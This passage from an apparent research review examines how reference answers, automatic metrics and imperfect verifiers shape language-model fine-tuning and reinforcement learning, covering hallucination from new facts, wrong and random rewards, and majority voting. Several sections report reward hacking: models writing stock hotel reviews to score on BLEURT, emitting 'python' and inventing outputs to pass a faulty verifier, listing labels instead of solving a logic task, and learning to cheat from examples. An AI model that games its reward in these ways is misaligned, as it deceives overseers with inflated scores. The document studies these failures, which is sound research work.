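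The imitation models did poorly on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google. ChatGPT scored 31 on the same test.

| Training data | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT replies | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

The broad mix more than doubled the overlap with ChatGPT's wording and lowered factual accuracy. Some of that fall may come from the scoring, because Natural Questions uses exact match and a chatty model can lose marks for answering in a full sentence. The gain in the last row may partly come from learning to answer briefly, since its 6,000 short examples showed the model how to do that but can't have contained many of the test's answers. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, though, because broad imitation also failed to improve scores on MMLU, which is multiple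 choice, and on HumanEval's programming problems.

Models probably learn form first because it lowers the fine-tuning loss more. Suppose a reference reply has 20 words, of which 19 follow the usual form of such replies and the last is a year the model doesn't know. If training raises the probability of each of the 19 words from 0.5 to 0.8, the loss falls by 19 × log(0.8/0.5), or 8.9. Raising the probability of the year from 0.01 to 1 lowers the loss by only 4.6. Learning the form also helps with thousands of other replies, while learning the year helps only with this one.

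Crowd workers without specialist knowledge easily miss this kind of error. Gudibande and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a judge, and its ratings showed the same trends. A benchmark that relies on a judge model may therefore also reward imitation of style.

### Correct references that lead to wrong answers

Gudibande and colleagues also repeated a warning from the researcher John Schulman and others that fine-tuning a model on references containing facts it doesn't know may teach it to guess. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test of this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

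The researchers first established what the model, Google's PaLM 2-S, already knew. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples and collected 17 answers per set. If none of the 170 answers was right, they called the fact unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the best point, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm, mainly because the model hadn't yet learned them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and the harm was large. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% at the early stopping point and 25.8% at the end. Its accuracy on questions the original model had answered reliably fell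 from 95.6% to 55.8%.

A straight-line formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned, and U is the same for unknown facts. Take a training set that is half known and half unknown. When the model has learned only the known half, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6%. When it has learned both halves, and so matches every reference in the training set, the formula gives 36.4%.

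The references in this experiment were true. Training on them still made the model answer other questions wrongly, so better references would not have solved the problem.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same effect in newer models and looked for its cause. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The model's accuracy on known facts left out of training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. The table shows the results of training only part of the network. Attention layers pass information between words, and earlier work links the feed-forward layers to storing facts.

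| What they trained | New facts | Known facts in training | Known facts left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Whole model, no new facts in the data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

When only the attention layers were trained, the model learned how to answer such questions but almost none of the new facts, and it forgot very little. This suits a developer who only wants to teach a format.

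For developers who do want to teach new facts, Kaplan and colleagues tested a way to reduce forgetting by adding a penalty to the loss. They first trained the model briefly on known facts and saved a copy. In the main training, the penalty grew as the model's word probabilities moved away from the copy's. Forgetting dropped from about 15 points to about 2, and the model learned the new facts nearly as well as it did without the penalty.

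Schulman's explanation was that the model learns a habit of answering regardless of what it knows. New facts may also push old ones out of limited space. Kaplan and colleagues tested both explanations with invented facts about invented places. When the places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", learning that they were in Greece made the model give wrong answers about real cities such as Milan. When the names were random codes, even a million new facts caused almost no forgetting. A general habit of guessing, or a shortage of space, should have caused errors in both cases. The more likely cause is interference between facts that the model represents in similar ways.

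This doesn't rule out Schulman's worry, because Kaplan and colleagues counted only mistakes on questions that the model used to get right, not on questions it could never answer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites work from 2024 in which fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions in the same way that their training data did. If the reference answers to those questions were always confident, the model's answers would be too.

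Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary training set of general instructions and replies. The share of replies that a judge model preferred rose from 38.8% to 50.5%, while accuracy on known facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5% by the end of training. With the penalty, the figures were 52.3% and 85.2%. Forgetting from imitation therefore seems real but modest here, and the penalty seems to prevent it without making the replies less preferred.

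### Rewarding a metric

In reinforcement learning on a metric, the aim is to maximise the average score of the outputs that the policy writes. Training moves the policy in the direction

gradient = E[ (s(y, y*) − b) × ∇ log π(y | x) ]

where y is an output that the policy has sampled for the prompt x, y* is the reference, s is the metric and b is a baseline, often the average score of several outputs for the same prompt. Outputs that score above the baseline become more likely and the rest less likely. The reference enters only through the metric, and correctness doesn't enter at all.

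This matters because the policy generates its own candidates. With fine-tuning or an exact-match reward, the reference is the only target. A graded metric also rewards outputs that no person wrote or anticipated, and training can push the policy toward the ones whose scores are far too high.

*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) trained a model to summarise news with ROUGE-L as the reward. The version trained on ROUGE alone scored highest on ROUGE-L, but human readers found its summaries less readable than those of a model trained in the ordinary way. They found the summaries from a version trained on both objectives the most readable.

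Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used ROUGE to choose among many candidate summaries. Quality stopped rising sooner, and at a lower level, than when they chose with a reward model trained on human preferences. But when they trained a policy too hard against the reward model, people began to prefer the summaries less, even though the reward model's scores kept rising.

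### A sentence that scores well against any reference

BLEURT, a learned metric meant to improve on word overlap, led to a more extreme failure. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained small translation models in the ordinary way, then continued training with one of several metrics as the reward. For each source sentence, the model produced 12 candidates, and training shifted probability towards those with better scores.

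When a model was trained to translate English to German with BLEURT as the reward, its BLEURT score rose by 15%, but its BLEU score fell to zero and its COMET score went from positive to strongly negative. The model had largely stopped translating. Whatever the English sentence was about, it often wrote a clumsy German hotel review praising the location and the helpful staff. The two most common versions of this review made up 1,075 of the 3,003 outputs on the test set.

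The review scored 0.87 on BLEURT when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was a sentence wishing the reader sunshine. BLEURT scores mostly lie between 0 and 1, so these are high, even though the review has nothing to do with any of the references.

The outputs' lack of variety also shows the extent of the collapse. Yan and colleagues measured variety by entropy, which was 11.55 for the human references, about the highest possible value for a test set of this size. For the BLEURT-trained model it was 6.58, as if the model had chosen among only 96 equally common sentences.

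Optimising for BLEURT also severely lowered scores on the other metrics for English to Chinese, though not for translation into English. BARTScore, which is based on the probability a language model assigns to the text, rewarded German to English outputs that did little more than repeat the word "Mallorca".

Yan and colleagues trace the hotel reviews to the training data. The German and English corpus contains many similar reviews, so the translation model could easily produce one. BLEURT's training data came partly from the same kind of source, and they suggest that this made it score such sentences too highly. For BARTScore, they attribute the problem to its design, since text that is easy to generate tends to get a high probability. Both explanations are plausible, but the training data explains what the model wrote better than it explains why BLEURT rated it so highly. Retraining BLEURT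 without the reviews would test this more directly.

Two remedies worked. In one, Yan and colleagues combined the metric with the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

loss = λ × (loss from the metric) + (1 − λ) × (loss on the reference's words)

The hotel review scores well on the first part but very badly on the second, because a model that produces it gives the reference's words a very low probability. The best results came with λ at 0.4 or 0.6. This is much the same mixture that had restored readability for Paulus and colleagues.

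The other remedy was to average BLEURT with a second metric, either BERTScore or COMET, so that a sentence has to exploit flaws in both to score well. Entropy returned to 11.55, and with BLEURT and COMET together, scores on COMET and a related metric rose by about 14.5%. However, Yan and colleagues judged these remedies mainly by other automatic metrics, and they acknowledge that a flaw shared by all the metrics would go unnoticed. WMT25's automatic ranking later showed that such a shared flaw can be serious.

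Stopping earlier would also have helped. Before the collapse, training with BLEURT as the reward had raised COMET scores too, although BLEU and BERTScore had already begun to fall. A developer watching only BLEURT would have had no reason to stop, because BLEURT peaked after the collapse, at step 5,750. When COMET was the reward, its score peaked at step 550.

### Verifier errors that a model can learn to trigger

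The BLEURT experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit a metric's flaw during training, but not which flaws it will exploit. To study that, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately added errors to a perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, so they could always tell whether an answer was correct. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, which began at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with the perfect verifier.

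They compared random errors, which strike right or wrong answers regardless of their content, with systematic ones that depend on something in the response:

- Random errors mostly slowed learning.
- When the verifier rejected right answers in a common mathematical format, the model learned to avoid the format, and training was again only slower.
- When the verifier accepted answers that were merely close, accuracy rose at first and then stuck below its normal level.
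- When it accepted any response containing a certain word, the result depended on the word.

Gupta and Joshi report that a model trained with a sound verifier reached a final accuracy of 85.6%. When the verifier also accepted anything containing "Certainly", the model reached 64.3%. When the word was "python", it ended at 0.6%, far below where it had started.

A model that opens with "Certainly!" usually does the sum as before, but one that writes "python" tends to write a short program and, since it can't run it, make up the output. The verifier accepts the response either way, so training made the behaviour more common along with the word.

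Suppose a policy answers correctly 20% of the time. A response with the magic word always earns a reward of 1, while other responses earn 0.2 on average. Training therefore favours the word even if every response that contains it is wrong. Once nearly all responses contain it, they all earn the same reward, so the reward does not push the policy back towards accuracy.

Egashira and colleagues predict the outcome from what they call conditional advantage. For each response, they take its true reward, subtract the average for that question and divide by the standard deviation. They then average the result over the responses that contain the trigger. If two of four responses to a question are right, each right one has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. A trigger that appears only in the wrong ones then has a conditional advantage of −1.

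Among the many three-token phrases tested as triggers, common ones with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. Phrases with a positive advantage led to a plateau, even when they were rare at first, because training made them more common along with the right answers. Rare phrases with a negative advantage usually disappeared before the policy could exploit them.

The verifier's error rate at the start of training is therefore a poor guide to how training will go, because the policy can make those errors far more common. If "python" appears in 3% of wrong responses and the verifier makes no other mistakes, J is 0.97. From that value one would expect only slightly slower learning, but it describes only the errors on the policy's current responses.

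Another experiment supports the same point. Egashira and colleagues first used a verifier that accepted wrong answers within a set distance above or below the true value. They then halved this range, so that the verifier accepted errors only above the true value or only below it. The one-sided verifier made fewer errors but led to worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because it pushed all the model's mistakes in one direction. This weakens the argument that rewarding 199 when the answer is 200 must help. A graded reward is at least higher for 200 than for 199, while a tolerance rewards both equally.

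False negatives did much less damage, even in an extreme case where the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that caused the language-identification software to misclassify its answers. Both models recovered their accuracy in arithmetic, but neither gave clear answers in English.

When accuracy had plateaued, using the perfect verifier in one step out of ten was enough to bring the model close to its normal accuracy. To prevent a collapse, Egashira and colleagues had to use it in every second step, and in most cases the model still produced the trigger alongside correct work.

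These results come from small models on one simple task, with errors the researchers planted, so natural errors may be harder to exploit. The evidence from real verifiers is mixed. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark whose checker tested only the predicted labels. Trained models learned to list labels instead of finding the rule behind them, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. In contrast, training on MBPP's lenient tests inflated the reward without changing accuracy on new problems, and false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. Policies have also exploited judge models that were given the reference answer.

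A model can also learn to cheat from the examples it imitates. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers fine-tuned six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which showed cheating on the verifier. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six models began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real success rate collapsed. Removing the examples with incorrect answers prevented this. A small share of bad references may therefore do little harm during fine-tuning but much more during later reinforcement learning.

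### Why the BLEU reward didn't lead to collapse

In BLEUBERI, by contrast, Chang and colleagues used BLEU as a reward and got models about as good as those trained with a reward model. Several explanations are possible, and the evidence supports some better than others.

The choice of references affects how much a model gains from training. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, unsuitable references could remove nearly all the benefit, but they left the model roughly where it started rather than making it much worse. Better references would not have prevented the BLEURT-trained model's failure, because its hotel review scored well against any reference.

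Chang and colleagues also trained only briefly, making one pass through 5,000 prompts. Both Gekhman's and Yan's experiments suggest that stopping early avoids much of the harm. But a policy can find an easy exploit quickly. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment with close answers, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, after some 12,800 responses. Chang and colleagues sampled several responses to each prompt, so their models probably had enough attempts to find an equally easy exploit. Short training may have prevented slower kinds of drift, but it can't be a complete explanation.

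The starting model probably matters more. Yan and colleagues used small networks that had seen only translation data, while Chang and colleagues began with models that had already read a great deal of text. A model that already writes fluently mostly samples fluent candidates, so training rarely rewards garbled text that contains the right words. Chang and colleagues also had to fine-tune Llama on 50,000 examples before using the BLEU reward, because the original model followed instructions poorly. A capable model can still exploit errors, though. According to Gupta and Joshi, a policy must be able to produce an error's trigger to exploit it, and stronger models can produce more triggers.

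Room for improvement may matter as much as strength. Chang and colleagues' models had the knowledge to answer well but little training in using it, and BLEUBERI worked best on prompts where their first attempts had scored worst. When candidate answers differ a lot in quality, more of any gain in score reflects real improvement. Yan and colleagues had already selected their translation models by BLEU before using it as a reward, so there was little left to gain, and BLEU peaked within 200 steps in all six translation directions. BLEUBERI's models also stayed below the official instruction-trained versions of the same models, averaging 44.6 against 51.2 for Qwen2.5-7B. Its success shows that training on BLEU can close part of the gap between a raw model and a well-trained one, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen to a model that is already well trained.

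BLEU itself may be harder to exploit than BLEURT. No fixed sentence can share many four-word sequences with thousands of different references, so a hotel review would score close to zero on most of them. To raise its BLEU score across many prompts, a policy has to predict what each reference contains, which requires responding to the prompt. This would explain why training on BLEU didn't lead to total collapse. Milder harm is still possible, since ROUGE has the same property and training on it made summaries less readable in 2017. Using BLEU to train one model for much longer, and another that already follows instructions well, would help distinguish these explanations.

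### Using a reference as evidence

A similarity reward holds back a model that could do better than its references. In *VCap*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this when training a model to describe images. Their judge model receives the image, a reference caption and the trained model's caption. It looks for details in the reference that the model's caption omits or contradicts, and checks each disagreement against the image. If the image shows that the reference is wrong, the model is not penalised.

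They analyse the idea with a simple model. Suppose an image contains N facts, the reference mentions m of them at random, and the policy's caption gets c facts right. The chance that the caption covers everything in the reference is

(c / N) × ((c − 1) / (N − 1)) × …

with m factors in all. For an image with 20 facts and a reference that mentions two, this is 0.24 if the caption gets 10 facts right, 0.55 if it gets 15 right, and 1 only if it gets all 20. The policy doesn't know which two facts the reference will contain, so it does best by covering as many as it can. Invented details carry a similar risk, because each may contradict something in the reference. A longer reference makes the penalties steeper but doesn't change which caption is best.

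The training seems to have worked. On the factuality part of CapMAS, a test of image descriptions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 76.3 before training and 81.5 after. Lu and colleagues then had the trained model write new references and repeated the training from the same starting model. This second version scored 86.4, compared with 82.0 for GPT-5.4.

The argument assumes that the reference is a random sample of the facts, which is doubtful. Captions by similar models probably leave out the same things, such as small objects in the background, and the policy is never penalised for omitting a fact that no reference mentions. The judge's reward is also a set of marks from 0 to 10, not the probability in the formula. When people compared captions in pairs, the reward matched their preference 61.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A policy could learn to exploit a judge that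 disagrees with people this often, even though the judge can see the image.

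## Whether wrong reference answers harm training

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a reference's exact words, even when the reference is wrong. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own answers, and the reference is used only to determine which of them are rewarded. A wrong reference can therefore mislead the policy only if the policy sometimes gives that wrong answer. Some researchers have concluded that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) doesn't need reliable references, because models improved in their experiments even with wrong or random rewards. Others have re-examined those experiments and found that wrong references do substantial harm.

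### From rewards to advantages

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

Suppose the right answer is 7, and two of the eight answers in a group are 7. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

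Now suppose the reference is 6 by mistake, and one of the eight answers is 6. That answer gets +2.65, while the two right answers get −0.38, the same as the other wrong ones. If none of the eight answers is 6, all the rewards are equal, so the question gives no training signal, right or wrong.

### The effect of random errors

As explained earlier, random errors scale the training signal by J = 1 − a − b, where a is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and b the share of right answers that it rejects. To see why, let p be the share of the policy's answers that are right. The mean reward is then

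p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + pJ

Subtracting this from the average reward for each kind of answer gives the push on that kind:

right answers: (1 − b) − (a + pJ) = J(1 − p)

wrong answers: a − (a + pJ) = −Jp

With a perfect verifier, J is 1, and the push is 1 − p on right answers and −p on wrong ones. Random errors multiply both by J. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.3, J is 0.6. For a policy that is right a quarter of the time, the push then shrinks from 0.75 to 0.45 on right answers and from −0.25 to −0.15 on wrong ones. Estimating the direction of training equally well takes about 2.8 times as many answers (1/0.6²). At J = 0 the rewards carry no information about correctness, and when J is negative, training pushes the policy towards wrong answers.

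Gupta and Joshi point out that this result is exact only before the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. The division matters most on hard questions. If only 1% of a large group's answers are right, the errors in the example shrink the push on right answers to 19% of its normal size, rather than 60%. This happens because the false positives make the rewards vary much more. With no false positives and b at 0.4, J is still 0.6, but the push shrinks only to 77%. This may partly explain why false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J in the earlier experiment on code.

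### Evidence that models tolerate errors

Gupta and Joshi describe a 2025 experiment in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right ones 0. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without flips. Over the whole training set, a and b are both 0.4, so J is 0.2, and learning should be slow but in the right direction. With half the questions flipped, J is 0 and the model didn't learn, as the formula predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, when J was still 0.4, so a positive J doesn't guarantee success.

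In another study in the survey, Plesner and colleagues (2026) trained models on code and concluded that an imperfect verifier is good enough. When they flipped every reward in up to 15% of groups, the best validation reward stayed within 2 points of normal. Flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Normalisation within the group may explain the difference. If every answer in a group is wrong, flipping all the rewards leaves them equal, so the group still has no effect on training. Flipping only one reward gives a wrong answer a large advantage. In groups of eight, a 10% chance of flipping each reward means that at least one is flipped in 57% of groups.

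According to Gupta and Joshi, Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that rewarding answers at random raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reports that training with references that were supposed to be entirely wrong also raised the score by up to 24 points. If those references were all wrong, collecting correct ones would add only about 5 points.

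### References that really were wrong

Zhu and Kang doubted that the supposedly wrong references were actually wrong. Shao and colleagues had taken them from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own answers, keeping those that didn't match the answer key. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of them and found that eight were right but hadn't matched because of the problems mentioned earlier, the incomplete key and missed equivalences.

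They then checked the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, a rule-based checker compared the supposedly wrong reference with that list, and GPT-5 looked for equivalent answers that the checker had missed. The researchers inspected samples of GPT-5's decisions and revised its instructions until they found no errors in a sample of 100. As noted earlier, this check found that 16.4% of the references were correct, and removing them left 12,769 problems. The original set therefore probably had about 2,500 problems with correct references, enough to teach a model something. Some correct references may remain, since a sample of 20 would include eight only about once in a hundred times if the true share were 16.4%.

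Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set of wrong references and compared it with the same model trained on correct ones. The model trained on wrong references scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC (the last two are sets of competition problems). It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box. It did slightly better than the untrained model when each had one attempt at a problem, but up to 6.1 points worse when they had several. Much of the apparent benefit of wrong references therefore seems to come from learning the answer format, and the training narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

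The damage grew with the share of wrong references, from an average loss of 1.5 points across the benchmarks when 10% were wrong to 9.8 points when all were. The model also wrote shorter solutions. During training it earned a reward 149% higher than with correct references, because the wrong ones were answers it already tended to give. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which the model becomes more confident in its existing mistakes and explores fewer alternatives.

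They also used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as references. Accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's, even though the policy should rarely give the same number as the reference. One possible reason is that a rare match has a large effect. In a group of 16 answers, a single rewarded one gets an advantage of +3.9, so a few lucky guesses may teach the policy to guess. This experiment differs from rewarding answers by a coin toss, although people describe both as training on random rewards.

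Changing the training algorithm didn't solve the problem. With half of the references wrong, Zhu and Kang tested five alternatives to ordinary GRPO, and all scored at least 3.1 points below GRPO with correct references. One was Cai and colleagues' correction for false negatives, which failed even when given the true error rate. That correction makes the average push on right answers zero over the whole training set, but with a wrong reference, every right answer to that question is marked wrong. The policy therefore learns to avoid right answers to some questions and to prefer them on others.

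### Errors made by human annotators

Zhu and Kang then studied mistakes that people had made. They took 600 training questions from BIRD, the collection of questions and database queries whose test set was found unreliable in the audits described earlier. One researcher proposed a correction to each faulty item and another checked it. They corrected 372 items, or 62%, which is the error rate mentioned earlier.

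They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original 600 items and again on the corrected ones. Training on the original items produced scores 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. Five models are a small sample, but all of them did worse, and they were much larger than the models in most such experiments. The result also shows that wrong references can do harm even when nobody has deliberately built them from a model's own mistakes.

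The test set in this experiment was a version of BIRD that another group had corrected. A model trained on faulty queries may learn the annotators' mistakes, such as counting kindergarten pupils in a question about grades 1 to 12. An uncorrected test set would count some of those mistakes as correct and could hide part of the harm.

### Why random rewards helped Qwen

This does not explain how random rewards could improve a model. If the verifier accepts half of all answers at random, a and b are both 0.5 and J is 0, so training should not push the model towards right answers.

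Shao and colleagues suggested that the cause was clipping, a rule that limits how far each update can usefully change a token's probability, typically to within 20% of its old value. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85, which would have to rise to an impossible 1.02 to reach the upper limit, whereas a token at 0.5 reaches it at 0.6. Random rewards may therefore reinforce outputs that were already very likely, which would raise accuracy if those outputs were right.

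Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen had memorised the right answers, which made it more likely to give them. When they showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems published after Qwen2.5's release, Qwen completed none and answered 2.0% correctly.

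The starting score was also misleadingly low because it was measured with the chat template, the fixed markup that marks where a question begins and ends. Before training, Qwen scored much higher on MATH-500 without the template, and much of the gain from training only brought it back to that level.

To rule out memorisation, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen on 700 of each kind. Correct rewards steadily improved its results, random rewards gave small and unstable gains at best, and inverted rewards led to collapse. Because the answers were long decimals, the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers, so the test differed from MATH-500 in its scoring as well as in the absence of memorised answers.

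Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for further evidence inside the trained model. On MATH-500, Qwen became more certain of the answers but worse at predicting the full text. Llama and OLMo, an open family of models, became less certain of the answers and also worse at predicting the full text. Yan and colleagues could increase or reduce Qwen's gain by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in its middle layers. On LiveMathBench, there was a small gain on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random, which is consistent with the model learning a format.

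Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both explanations in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the model often improved more with clipping turned off. Random rewards also helped a version of Llama that had learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Without clipping, its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, although training broke down soon afterwards. A smaller Qwen model, which might also have memorised the test, did not make similar gains.

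This is good evidence that clipping isn't necessary, but weaker evidence against memorisation. Chen and colleagues say that the Llama model's base model and teacher had both seen MATH-500 material. The small Qwen model's failure shows only that memorisation may not be enough.

Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to strong models, which write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident. For a group of G answers, n of them right, they calculate the expected damage as

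n(G − n) / G

In a group of 16, this is 4 when 8 answers are right and 3 when either 12 or 4 are right, so the average damage doesn't distinguish strong models from weak ones. The formula also equals the total push that right answers would get from a perfect verifier, so random rewards remove the whole signal on average for every model, as J = 0 implies. The calculation may help explain why strong models train more steadily, but not why their accuracy rises.

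In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (September 2026), Mao, Yu and colleagues found gains from random rewards on synthetic arithmetic problems, where leaked answers can't be the full explanation. They compared two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main training on web text and one after a further 5 billion tokens of more selected material. Both learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. With answers written by the earlier version, the average gain was 0.6 points for the earlier version and 4.5 for the later one. With answers written by the later version, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. The difference between the two versions' gains must come from the model that was learning, since everything else was the same.

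The averages hide large differences between runs that are due to luck. In the group with an average gain of 4.5 points, the best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%. The other 15 therefore gained less than half a point on average, close to what one would expect when J = 0. Reporting only the best run would give a very different impression.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. Random tokens have no answer to remember, so training must have made the model better at using skills it already had. Familiarity with maths problems could still matter, because the later OLMo training material included text chosen for such tasks.

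The cause may therefore differ between models and tests, with memory mattering for Qwen on MATH-500 and unused skills mattering elsewhere. Either way, the gains don't show that wrong references are safe. A wrong reference rewards the same mistake every time the question comes up, while rewards assigned by coin toss don't favour any particular wrong answer.

### Random flips and repeated mistakes

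Gupta and Joshi argue that much of the conflict disappears once one separates random flips from wrong references that follow the model's own errors. The formula for J helps to explain why. When a reference is wrong, the verifier rejects every right answer to that question, so b is 1 and

J = 1 − a − 1 = −a

where a is the share of the policy's wrong answers that match the reference. If the policy never gives that answer, J is 0 and the question is merely wasted. If it does, J is negative and training reinforces the mistake. When a share e of all references is wrong, the average is roughly

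J = (1 − e) − e × a

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this difference by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with some of the reference answers replaced. The replacements were either strings that the model was unlikely to write or, in a separate condition, wrong answers that it had just given. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks and on three tests of science and general knowledge. The untrained model scored 24.8 and 27.7 respectively.

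| Wrong references | Maths, unlikely answers | Maths, model's own errors | Other tests, unlikely answers | Other tests, model's own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

The model finished far above its starting point when unlikely strings replaced 90% of the references, leaving only 80 problems with correct ones, but it finished below its starting point when its own errors replaced the same share. The formula accounts for this sudden change. When half of the references are wrong, J can't fall below zero whatever the policy does. When 90% are wrong, J falls below zero if more than 11% of the policy's wrong answers match the references.

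At 50% and 70%, the two kinds of error had almost the same effect on mathematics, but the model's own errors did clearly more harm on the other tests. A developer who tested only mathematics could miss this extra harm. The experiment is close to a worst case, because Yang and colleagues kept updating the wrong references to match the model's current mistakes. A fixed answer key, by contrast, may contain a mistake that the model makes early in training and later stops making.

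The wrong references in real answer keys probably include both kinds, as the contrast between FrontierMath and BIRD suggested, so a key's error rate is not enough to predict how much it will harm training.

The disagreement is also partly about how large a loss is tolerable. In Lv and colleagues' test, the MATH-500 score fell 3.8 points with 40% of the questions flipped, and they called this robust. In Zhu and Kang's test, the best algorithm lost about 3 points with 50% of the references wrong, and they called wrong references destructive. The comparison is rough because the models and algorithms differ, but the two groups drew very different conclusions from fairly similar losses.

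Random errors can still be harmful when a developer has no time for the extra training they require, or when the set-up makes training unstable. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, purely random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study trained for a fixed time without clipping, and restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test. J at the start of training is also a poor predictor of the outcome if the policy can learn to trigger a verifier's false positives, as in the experiments with "python".

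### References chosen by majority vote

A model can also supply its own references. In test-time reinforcement learning, it answers each question many times and uses the most common answer as the reference. Nobody has to know the right answer, but a frequent mistake can become the reference.

Training without reference answers can work surprisingly well on small sets. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 answers per question and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the MATH-500 questions without their references. Its score on the same questions rose from 32.7% to 73.0%, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score rose from 48.6% to 63.7%. Some of Qwen's gain may again come from memorised answers, but Llama had shown little sign of memorisation.

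Training on majority votes can also work slightly better than training on references that are often wrong. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on majority votes alone averaged 36.9 on the mathematics benchmarks, while models trained with half of their references wrong scored 36.1 or 35.5. Yang and colleagues got better results by combining the two sources, replacing a reference with the majority answer only when that answer stayed the same over time and its share of the votes was rising. This raised the score to 44.9 when the wrong references were unlikely strings and to 41.9 when they were the model's own errors.

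Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which, at the start of training, 92% of the rewards were correct even though only 37% of the majority answers used as references were. For example, a model might give 20 wrong answers to a hard question, of which two are 6 and the other 18 are all different. The reference becomes 6 because it is the most common answer, but the other 18 still correctly get a reward of 0.

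The 92% is only partly reassuring, because GRPO weights rewards unequally. In the example, the mean reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation 0.3, so the two answers of 6 each get an advantage of +3. If 16 of the 20 answers had agreed, each would have got only +0.5. GRPO therefore reinforces the majority answer most strongly when the fewest answers agree, which is when the vote is most likely to be wrong. When Yu and colleagues removed this normalisation, Qwen's score rose from 73.0% to 75.0% on MATH-500 and from 15.8% to 20.6% on AIME 2024.

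Longer training on large sets is much riskier. A policy can earn the full reward by giving the same answer every time, whether or not it is right, and each update makes the next vote more unanimous. Gupta and Joshi report that in one run the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In another run, the policy's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward rose.
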